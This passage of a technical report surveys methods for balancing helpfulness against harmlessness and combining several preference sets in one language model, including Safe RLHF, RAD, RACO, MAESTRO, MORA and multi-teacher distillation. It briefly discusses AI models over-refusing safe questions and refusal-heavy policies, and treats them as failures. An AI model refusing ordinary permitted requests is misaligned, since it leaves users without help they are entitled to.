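Whichever method the developer uses, the tests should include new pairs from every earlier set and a model trained only on the latest set. Some results suggest a specific problem:

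| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs keep their accuracy, but other pairs from the same set lose it | The model is memorising the stored pairs | Store more pairs, and more varied ones |
| Earlier scores hold, but the new set scores far below a model trained on it alone | The protection is blocking new learning | Weaken the penalty or allow more directions |
| Earlier scores fall almost as much as in plain staged training | The method is protecting the wrong things | Add replay or an output penalty |
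| Safety scores rise, but the model refuses safe questions | The new preference is spreading to prompts where it does not belong | Add safe prompts to the training data, or give the earlier preference more weight |
| Margins on stored pairs keep growing while answers become repetitive | DPO is overtraining on the stored pairs | Use fixed targets, as COPR does, or replay each pair less often |

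## Balancing preferences that apply to the same answer

People sometimes judge the same answer for two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness in the locked-car example. If no available answer is best on both, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and recognising the task does not help with that decision.

### The Pareto front and weighted sums

One answer dominates another if it scores at least as well on every preference type and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the answers that no other available answer dominates. Researchers compare policies in the same way, using their average scores on each preference type. A policy below the front can improve on one preference type without getting worse on any other, until it reaches the front, where raising one score means lowering another.

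The usual way to pick a point on the front is to add the rewards together, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$r_w(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)$$

Suppose there are three possible answers to the locked-car question. A gives full instructions, B explains how a roadside service opens a car and what proof of ownership to have ready, and C declines to help. These invented scores are out of 10:

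| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score, *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| B | 5.5 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.25 | 5.3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both qualities, so all three are on the front. But B never has the highest weighted score, because A scores higher than B when *w* is above 0.46 and C scores higher than B when *w* is below 0.53, so at least one of them beats B at every weight. If a developer raised *w* gradually, the model would give C until *w* reached 0.5 and then switch to A.

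Weighted sums can select a moderate answer if it is good enough. With scores of (6, 6), B would win for any *w* between 0.43 and 0.57. Lee and colleagues give a real example from a model they trained to follow different weights. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model lists some if only helpfulness counts and refuses if only harmlessness counts. At equal weights, it lists animals and adds advice about laws and licences.

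A policy that alternates between A and C averages 5.5 on both qualities, which equals B on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness. If only averages matter, giving up B loses nothing. But half of users then get the full instructions, half get a refusal, and nobody gets the moderate answer.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model softens this result. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the best policy at *w* = 0.5 gives B 28% of the time when β is 1 and 4% of the time when β is 0.1.

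Experiments in simple simulated environments show the same gap. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), learning with 11 weightings missed solutions wherever the front curved inwards, as it does at B. Even where weighted sums can reach the front, results from evenly spaced weights may bunch together in one part of it. *SURF* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the weights between runs.

### Alternatives to a weighted sum

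Other rules make different choices from the same three answers:

| Rule | What the model gives |
|---|---|
| Smallest weighted shortfall from the best scores, with equal weights | B |
| Most helpful answer with a harmlessness of at least 5 | B |
| Most helpful policy with an average harmlessness of at least 5 | A 57% of the time, C 43% |
| Highest product of the two scores | B |
| Most harmless answer, with helpfulness only breaking ties | C |

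The shortfall rule, or Chebyshev scalarisation, compares each answer with the best available score on each quality, here 9 and 9. A falls short by 0 and 7, B by 3.5 and 4, and C by 7 and 0. The rule picks the answer whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest, so it avoids answers that are very bad on any one quality. In the simulated environments, it found several solutions that weighted sums had missed, but it didn't find the whole front. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which applies the rule to the software around AI agents, notes that the rule's advantage matters only when the objectives conflict. On one of its benchmarks, a single design was best on both objectives.

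A constraint suits a developer who can say how much harm is acceptable but not how much helpfulness it is worth. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness, *r*, and another to score harm, *c*. It then looks for the most helpful policy whose average harm stays below a threshold *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

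As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training maximises *r* − λ(*c* − *d*) while adjusting λ to enforce the threshold. At any moment this is a weighted sum with λ as the weight on harm, so it never favours B either. A threshold on the average also lets refusals offset harmful answers. In the third row of the table, 57% of users get the full instructions, because refusing everyone else raises average harmlessness to 5.

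Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to averages for a similar reason. A policy that always causes a harm of 2 has the same average as one that causes none in 95% of cases and a harm of 40 in the rest. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference policy:

$$\int_0^1 v(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

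Here *Q*(*q*) is the harm level that a share *q* of responses do not exceed, and κ is the required improvement. The developer can choose *v*(*q*) to emphasise the worst responses, as a medical service might want. RAD's models were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's and less harmful. But the formula counts only improvements, so a policy could meet the requirement by reducing mild harms while making the worst ones worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value does not prove improvement across the whole distribution.

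Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets its threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average constraint with one that must hold with high probability.

In training GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, both between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). On that scale, A and C in the example earn 0.18 each and B earns 0.275. Because each answer's scores are multiplied separately, alternating between A and C still averages only 0.18.

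Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, it improved safety on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. They describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the two scores can favour a more helpful answer over a safer one. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets a reward of 0.63, while a fully safe answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6.

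A fixed order of priority makes sense when no amount of helpfulness could justify a harm. Taken literally, it selects C. Developers usually soften it by reducing harmlessness to a yes-or-no judgement, so that helpfulness decides among all the safe answers. BFPO, a method that *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes, builds such an order into training. It takes pairs ranked for helpfulness and sets a target for how far the model should shift towards the more helpful answer:

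$$\text{target} = \frac{\tfrac{3}{2}\,S_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{less}} - \alpha}{\tau}$$

The more helpful and less helpful answers each have their own *S*, which is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if not. With α at 0.5 and τ at 1, the target is 0.5 when both answers are safe and 1 when only the more helpful one is. It is −1 when only the less helpful one is safe, which trains the model to prefer the safe answer. The result depends heavily on the safety classifier's threshold.

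Choosing weights at the time of use avoids imposing one balance on everyone. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm as the model generates text, while other methods put the weights in the model's input. A children's app and a security company could then use the same model with different weights. However, whoever controls the weights can turn harmlessness down, so the developer may need to limit their range.

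### RACO: correcting conflicting gradients

Weighted sums are still the most common choice, and some recent methods try to get better results from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each preference type its own DPO loss, so they need no reward models. Like gradient surgery, their method, RACO, changes the update to reduce conflict. Each update has four steps:

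1. Compute the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> of each loss, and add them using the developer's weights *w*<sub>i</sub> to get *g*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Find a correction that would most help the objective that gains least from the update. The correction is a mixture of the gradients, with shares *p*<sub>i</sub>.
3. Cap each share at the developer's weight for that objective.
4. Scale the capped mixture to a fraction *c* of the length of *g*<sub>0</sub>, and add it to *g*<sub>0</sub>.

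$$g = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The cap is the new part. In an example from Chen and colleagues with weights of 5% and 95%, the uncapped correction gives the first objective a share of 69%. That correction has a cosine of −0.46 with *g*<sub>0</sub>, so it partly undoes the update the developer asked for. Capping the share at 5% raises the cosine to 0.98.

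The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People judged quality, and length alone determined conciseness. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B with each of three methods: RACO, DPO on a weighted sum of losses, and AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. Across five weightings, which gave quality between 20% and 80% of the weight, RACO achieved the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness on both models. With 80% of the weight on quality, it was the only method that also strengthened Llama's preference for concise summaries.

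In 60% of the pairs, however, the better summary was the longer one. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the winner on each quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a different summary wins on each quality, the two measurements add up to 1, so training cannot raise both. Any gain in their total must come from the other 40% of pairs. RACO therefore improved on both qualities by learning more from pairs without a conflict, rather than by resolving the conflicts.

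The second experiment used BeaverTails, with base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates of 53% to 77%. With 20% on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness, its lowest win rate was 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO's answers in that setting were slightly less harmless but much more helpful, but a developer who chose those weights might not want that tradeoff.

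Chen and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients rather than estimates from small batches, RACO can settle only where the weighted loss is flat. Plain training on that loss also settles at such points. RACO's advantage must therefore come from reaching a different flat point, or from taking a different path and stopping before it settles. In their small example, 100 updates of plain training brought the two losses to 2.87 and 0.06, while RACO brought them to 2.19 and 0.12. The weighted total was slightly lower for plain training, at 0.20 against 0.22. RACO did better on the less important objective and worse on the other, and a change of weights might have done the same.

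### Training on the weightings where the model does worst

Lee and colleagues train a single model to follow any weighting of preferences the user writes in the prompt. Similar methods draw their training weightings from a fixed distribution and maximise the average score, which can make the model worse on weightings that are rare and difficult. Suppose 90% of weightings are easy and score 5, while the rest score 3. If the easy ones rise to 6 and the others fall to 2, the average still increases from 4.8 to 5.6.

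The method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

*J*<sub>w</sub>(θ) is the average weighted reward of a model with parameters θ when its prompt asks for weights *w*. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour balanced weightings, extreme ones, or those that lean towards one quality, depending on α. Each round has three steps:

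1. Draw eight prompts and weightings, let the model answer, and score each answer on each quality relative to the rest of the batch.
2. Adjust α to make weightings with low scores more likely.
3. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 7B. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat, above a fixed reference point. The last column gives the lowest weighted reward across 11 weightings. Both measures are averages over five runs.

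| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

The two "soups" blend separately trained models, while Rewards-in-Context and Panacea each train one adjustable model. MAESTRO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of 11 models trained separately, one for each weighting, which took 101.9 GPU hours to train. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training. On summaries, where quality and faithfulness hardly conflict, its hypervolume was about the same as that of Bone Soups (1.48 and 1.47).

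Lee and colleagues also trained the model with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF to isolate the effect of the changing distribution. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's gain over the best fixed distribution was modest, so much of its lead in the table probably comes from training one model directly on the weighted reward. For humour and helpfulness, the gain was much larger, and the fixed distribution that worked best on the first pair was the worst of the three. With MAESTRO, the developer doesn't have to search for a suitable distribution for each pair.

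A model can score low on a weighting without needing more practice, because the best possible score differs between weightings. In the example with A, B and C, the best possible weighted score is 9 when only one quality counts but 5.5 when both count equally. So MAESTRO would tend to keep returning to balanced weightings even if the model already handled them perfectly. Measuring the distance from the best possible score would avoid this, but finding that score requires training a separate model for each weighting.

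### MORA: changing the prompts

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues trace the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. Over 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5, and sampling more did not help. They then trained Llama 3 with DPO on the best and worst answers to a mixture of safety and helpfulness prompts. The model became more than 99% harmless, but its win rate for helpfulness stayed at 53–54% however many answers they had sampled. They conclude that a prompt with a single purpose limits the combinations of rewards its answers can earn.

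Their method, MORA, therefore builds prompts with two purposes:

1. Select safety prompts whose answers average below 3.5 for helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four versions. One example joins a plan to get someone's car illegally towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy.
3. Sample eight answers to each version, label them safe or unsafe, and score them with a reward model. Discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.
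4. Keep the version with the largest gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers as a preference pair.

A good answer refuses the harmful request and fulfils the other. Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these pairs and trained two models in stages on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. The rest of the data came from UltraFeedback.

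| Model | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3 | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 | MORA | 99.7 | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MORA | 99.2 | 82.0 | 69.4 |

MORA reached 96.5% for harmlessness and 79.1% for helpfulness when the two datasets were mixed in one run. The best baselines scored about 94–95% and 69–70%. Order still mattered when training had two stages, with helpfulness ending at 73.2% when it came second but 64.4% when it came first.

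### Does MORA move the front?

The Pareto front for a given prompt depends on which answers are possible and how people score them. Training data changes neither, so MORA does not move the front for "How do I make a bomb?" A prompt that combines two requests has a different front, because an answer can be helpful on one request and harmless on the other. Huang and colleagues show that combined prompts have a better spread of rewards than pure safety prompts, but comparing two sets of prompts cannot show that the front moved for either.

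The benchmark results are better evidence, because every method was tested on the same ordinary prompts. MORA's models came closer to the best possible scores. But harmlessness was scored on openly harmful requests from AdvBench and helpfulness on everyday requests from AlpacaEval, so no answer counted towards both scores. A model that reliably tells the two kinds of request apart can do very well on both tests without giving a better answer about the locked car. Combined prompts probably teach this skill, since the model has to separate a harmful request from a harmless one within a single message. The skill is useful, but mainly when preferences differ between requests.

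The definition of helpfulness also accounts for part of the ceiling. Huang and colleagues told their judge not to mark answers down for being illegal or dangerous, so a refusal could hardly score well. Yuan and colleagues count clear refusals and constructive alternatives as helpful, which allows a better combination of scores on the same prompt.

Two more experiments would show what MORA adds. The first would train on the same harmful and harmless requests as separate prompts, choosing the pairs the same way. Harmlessness had already passed 99% without combined prompts in the sampling experiment, so the choice of pairs may explain much of that gain. The second would score every answer to a fixed set of borderline requests for both qualities, before and after training.

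### Who decides the balance

No point on the Pareto front dominates another, so choosing one requires a judgement about how much help would justify a given risk of harm. Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness do not include that judgement. Annotators do make it when asked for a single overall preference, but the trade-off is then decided by them and whoever wrote their instructions.

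Equal weights are not neutral, because a reward with a larger scale has more influence on the total, as in joint training. If harmlessness in the example were scored out of 100, C would beat A by 46 to 14.5 instead of tying. Thresholds and orders of priority are not neutral either, because they depend on someone's definition of harm.

At present, the company that trains the model usually decides how to balance the preferences. The test in OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the model may describe car thieves' methods only in broad terms. With RAD, the organisation that deploys the model decides how much to emphasise rare harms, while MAESTRO lets the user set the weights.

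Leaving the choice to users is reasonable for humour or brevity, since the result affects them. In the locked-car case, however, the person at risk may be the car's owner, who has no part in the conversation. Training can show the trade-offs of each option, such as how much helpfulness would be lost with a stricter threshold. The developer can publish those figures with the chosen balance, so that people outside the company can dispute the choice.

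## Building one model that holds several preference sets

A developer who wants one model to follow several preference sets must decide where to store them and how to select the right one for each prompt. These choices affect both the reward used in training and the policy that answers users.

### Rewards for several domains

The simplest arrangement is a separate reward model for each domain. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. These roles represent the domains of academic work, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Each domain's preference set ranks that domain's answer above the other three.

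Two of the preference sets contain opposite rankings of the academic and business answers to the same question, and nothing in the question shows which ranking applies. Separate models avoid this contradiction, but the developer has to know which model to use.

Data for a single domain is often scarce, so Cheng and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF and then fine-tuned it for each domain. Accuracy averaged 83.1%, compared with 77.9% without the general stage. Fine-tuning also made the models forget some general preferences. Adding a second term to the loss reduced this:

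$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation term trains the same network to predict the words of the preferred response. With μ at 0.1, the models kept much more of their accuracy on HH-RLHF, and their average accuracy in the new domains fell only to 82.9%. But no person judged these answers, because each label was set by the role ChatGPT was playing. The results show that a reward model can recognise a poet's or a manager's style, a task that is probably easier than predicting what real readers prefer.

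Developers still use separate rewards. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they trained an expert model in each domain with reward models tailored to that domain.

A gated reward model combines the standards in one network. It has several outputs, each scoring one quality, and a gate that sets their weights from the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

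ArmoRM, the open reward model in the WorldPM comparison, has this structure. In an invented example, its outputs are scores out of 10 for correctness, care and humour. An answer with a joke gets 8 for correctness, 3 for care and 10 for humour, and a plain answer gets 8, 8 and 2.

| Prompt | Weights on correctness, care, humour | Answer with a joke | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question on a baking forum | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
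| A question in a medical chat | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| "Is it normal to feel dizzy after a run?" | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The gate cannot classify the last question as coming from a forum or a patient, so it sets weights halfway between those for the two sources, and the joke scores slightly higher than the plain answer. A cautious developer could instead score each answer under both sets of weights and keep its lower score. The plain answer would then win by 5.6 to 5.5.

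Writing criteria for each prompt makes the gate unnecessary. For the dizziness question, the criteria might require the answer to name the warning signs that need urgent care, give the common harmless causes, and avoid joking about the symptom. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction following and creative writing as areas where developers use such rubrics. Because the method can only reward what somebody has put into words, Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that it will suit code better than fiction.

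Another option is a generative reward model, which reasons about responses before scoring them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the HelpSteer3 approach. The model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them. The team compared every pair among 16 responses to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons, whereas an ordinary reward model would need only 16 scores.

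### One network that infers the standard

A jointly trained policy can hold several preference sets without extra components. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum* that this can work well when prompts reveal their domain. They generated about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and a polite refusal to advise.

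In one run, researchers trained Mistral 7B to prefer refusals in medicine and finance but expert answers in law. The model gave the highest probability to the right kind of response for 100% of medical questions, 99% of financial ones and 98% of legal ones. Across the four combinations they report, the lowest figure was 90%. One network can therefore hold opposite preferences, at least when the domains are this easy to tell apart. But a developer who later wants expert answers in medicine has to train the model again.

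### Stating the standard in the input

If the prompt does not show which standard applies, the developer can add that information. During training, each prompt begins with a label such as "medical chat" or, as in MAESTRO, with a weight for each preference type, and the same label or weights determine how the response is rewarded. Panacea puts the preference weights in the adapter instead. Its adapter adds together several patterns of change to the model's parameters, and the user's weight for each preference sets the strength of the patterns reserved for it.

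Without the training, a model may not follow a new instruction reliably. When Shahriar and colleagues told the original Mistral model to avoid giving advice, GPT-4 judged that it complied on only 30% of medical questions, 20% of financial ones and 45% of legal ones. Newer models follow instructions better, so a developer should test a plain instruction before training anything.

If an app sends the wrong label, it will get a confident answer that follows the wrong standard. The model may also ignore the preference weights it is given. A developer can detect this by running the same prompts at several weight settings and checking whether the scores change.

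### Separate adapters with a router

A developer can also keep each set in its own adapter and let a small network, the router, choose which adapters to switch on. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Brainstacks*, built such a system on Gemma 3 12B for chat, code, maths, medicine and reasoning, in that order:

1. Add an adapter to the frozen model and train it on the first domain. Freeze it, then train another to correct the remaining errors.
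2. Repeat for each new domain, with all the earlier adapters switched on. Remove any part of the new adapter's output that lies along the 64 main directions of the earlier adapters' output.
3. For a sample of prompts, measure which combination of domains best predicts the reference answer. Train the router mainly on these results.
4. When a user sends a prompt, let the router give each domain a weight between 0 and 1. Domains below 0.12 stay off, while chat always gets at least 0.20.

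Freezing protects an adapter's weights, but other adapters can still disturb its output. In a smaller test with TinyLlama and four domains, the loss on chat rose from 0.85 to 1.78 when every adapter was on. Without the projection in step 2, it rose to 1.84, so the projection prevented only about 6% of the increase. With all ten adapters on, Gemma answered a question about a train's speed with gibberish about limits and variables, but the router restored coherent answers.

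However, the system did not measurably improve Gemma. On eight benchmarks with 200 questions each, score changes ranged from −3.5 to +3.0 points, all within a sampling error of about seven points. The average fell from 48.6% to 48.0%.

Training each adapter on top of earlier ones also makes the system fragile. When Abu Ayyash applied reinforcement learning to the code adapter in a separate experiment, the loss spiked to about 28 million and corrupted the adapter's weights. Every later adapter had learned to correct output that included the code adapter's contribution, so results got worse in all the later domains too. In response, Abu Ayyash saved the best weights during training, restored them after a spike, and completed stable imitation training before trying reinforcement learning. Training each adapter directly on the base model would confine such damage to one adapter, though the adapters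 might then interfere with each other more when combined.

Surprisingly, the measurements in step 3 showed that the chat and maths adapters together predicted the answer better than the medical adapter did for 97% of a small sample of medical prompts. Abu Ayyash concludes that adapters learn general skills, such as clear explanation and numerical reasoning, rather than only domain knowledge. A difference in format could also explain the result, because these prompts were short flashcards, while Gemma's medical adapters had trained on exam questions and research material. Either way, a domain's name is a poor guide to which adapter will help. A router for preferences should also choose by reward, because an adapter's success at predicting a reference answer does not show which of two answers people prefer.

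### Adding and averaging weight differences

Shahriar and colleagues' main method stores a preference as the difference between a model's weights before and after preference training. They call this an alignment vector:

$$\theta_{AV} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \theta = \theta_{\text{unaligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{AV}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Values in between weaken the preference, and negative values push the model towards the opposite preference. The researchers used DPO to train one model per domain to prefer expert answers over generic ones, and generic ones over refusals. The table shows which response the model favoured most often when they added only the medical vector.

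| λ for the medical vector | Medical questions | Financial questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expert, 75% | Expert, 81% | Expert, 78% |
| 0.5 | Expert, 95% | Expert, 100% | Expert, 100% |
| −0.7 | Generic, 44% | Expert, 59% | Expert, 58% |
| −1.2 | Refusal, 84% | Refusal, 77% | Refusal, 74% |

The vector controlled medical answers well, but it had nearly the same effect on finance and law. It seems to have captured a general tendency to give or withhold expert advice, with little specific to medicine. Vectors for less closely related preferences interfered less. Adding the medical vector to a model trained for safety and moving λ from −1 to 1 raised the preference for expert medical answers by 81 points, while safety accuracy varied by only 11.

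To set three domains separately, they added three vectors to the same model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{unaligned}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{med}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{fin}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{leg}}$$

With coefficients of −1, −1 and 0.6, the model favoured refusals for 46% of medical questions and 42% of financial ones, and expert answers for 78% of legal ones. Joint training had reached 100%, 99% and 98% on the same combination. The 78% for legal questions is no higher than the original model's rate, although the legal vector alone had reached 100% at a coefficient of 0.3. Most of the legal vector's effect probably cancelled spillover from the other two vectors.

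Three kinds of response in three domains give 27 combinations. A search over 9,261 settings found 22 in which the desired response was the most common in every domain. Shahriar and colleagues estimate that the search took 155 hours, about a twelfth of the time needed to train 27 joint models. Counting the 72 hours needed to train each of the three vectors reduces the saving to about a factor of five. A developer who needs only one combination can get a better model from a single joint run. Adding financial and legal questions with their usual preferences to the medical training data might also reduce the spillover.

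Averaging the weights of specialists trained from one model is the same as adding a fraction of each specialist's weight difference to that model. With three specialists, the fraction is a third, which may be too little to change the model's behaviour. Averaging gave poor results in Cai and colleagues' study of maths and chat.

### Distilling specialists into one model

Many developers in 2026 train a specialist for each domain and then teach one student model to imitate them all. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the specialists grade them:

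1. Fine-tune a base model on example answers from every domain.
2. Train a separate copy for each domain, with the rewards and settings that suit it.
3. Give the student a prompt and let it write a response. Send the response to that domain's specialist, which calculates how probable it would have found each token.
4. Make the student's tokens more likely where the specialist gave them a higher probability than the student did, and less likely where it gave them a lower one.

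The signal for token *y*<sub>t</sub>, given the prompt and the text so far, *s*<sub>t</sub>, is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the specialist gave it 60%, the signal is +0.69. If the student gave it 20% and the specialist 5%, the signal is −1.39. When the two agree, the signal is zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole response, but here every token gets its own signal. The student also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which would be missing from its training data if it only copied the specialists' finished answers.

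Ma and colleagues compared the main ways of combining domains on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the share of each specialist's improvement over the starting model that the combined model achieved.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning in stages | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
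| Imitating the specialists' saved answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Adding weight differences | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Distillation from specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Distillation performed most evenly across domains, but its lead over joint training was small. In ordinary test scores, it was ahead by 0.2 points in maths, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software score comes from a single attempt at each problem, so the 1.6-point difference could be noise. Distillation needed far fewer training examples than joint training, but each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 responses. In practice, distillation lets teams work in parallel, and a failed run affects only one domain.

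The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. The model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests and fell short by 2.2 and 0.8 points on the other two.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA put distillation in the middle of a staged pipeline, to repair damage from the earlier stages. After fine-tuning on example answers, they trained a model with 30 billion parameters in this order:

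1. Instruction following
2. Science questions, tool use and structured output, mixed in one stage
3. Distillation from three teachers
4. Human preferences
5. Long documents
6. Competitive programming
7. Software engineering

The first Nemotron-Cascade trained on human preferences before instruction following. The team later reversed the order because instruction training still harmed chat quality, while the new preference training hardly affected instruction following. They mixed three kinds of task in stage 2 because they saw no loss on any benchmark and the tasks took a similar time to check.

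Even so, scores drifted between stages. Some of the training with checkable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its maths, while preference training could weaken instruction following. For each group of benchmarks, the team therefore chose the checkpoint with the best validation score as the teacher:

| Teacher | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Maths | The model straight after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning |
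| Human preferences | A copy of the fine-tuned model, trained separately on human preferences |
| Instructions, science and tools | A checkpoint from the first two stages |

The maths teacher was thus an earlier version of the student that still had skills the student had lost in later training. All three teachers came from the same fine-tuned model, so they shared its vocabulary and remained fairly similar to it.

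The distillation signal is the one given above, corrected for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The correction divides each token's probability under the training software by its probability under the generating software. If this ratio is between 0.5 and 2, it multiplies the signal. Otherwise, the token has no effect. Each update used 512 responses, and training usually settled within 40 to 50 updates. The learning rate rose slowly over the first 30 updates because the gradients were much larger at the start.

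In a test with maths prompts alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 updates, which matched the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25. The team also compared distillation with direct preference training on ArenaHard, a chat test:

| Training | Updates | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
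| Human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached that level in a third of the updates, but its preference teacher had also needed preference training. The maths result is clearer evidence of recovery because the teacher was an earlier version of the same model, whereas the chat gains may be partly new learning. The IFBench score for instruction following barely changed over the rest of the pipeline, from 83.1 after the instruction-following stage to 82.9 in the finished model.

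### Other models built from specialists

Several other technical reports from 2026 describe the same approach:

- *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents distillation as an alternative to merging weights or training on the specialists' saved answers.
- *DeepSeek-V4* combines experts in areas such as maths, coding and instruction following. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it has more than ten teachers and compares their probabilities for every possible token.
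- *Motif 3* (2026) has seven specialists and uses only the probability of the token that the student wrote.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. Each prompt goes to exactly one, so the cost of grading does not grow with their number.
- *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) combines five experts, mostly in coding. It rejects weight merging and staged fine-tuning because improving one domain often made another worse.
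- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines one expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with another in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

Most of these specialists cover skills that a program can check. Beam's alignment expert and NVIDIA's preference teacher are more like the preference sets in this report.

### When specialists move too far from the student

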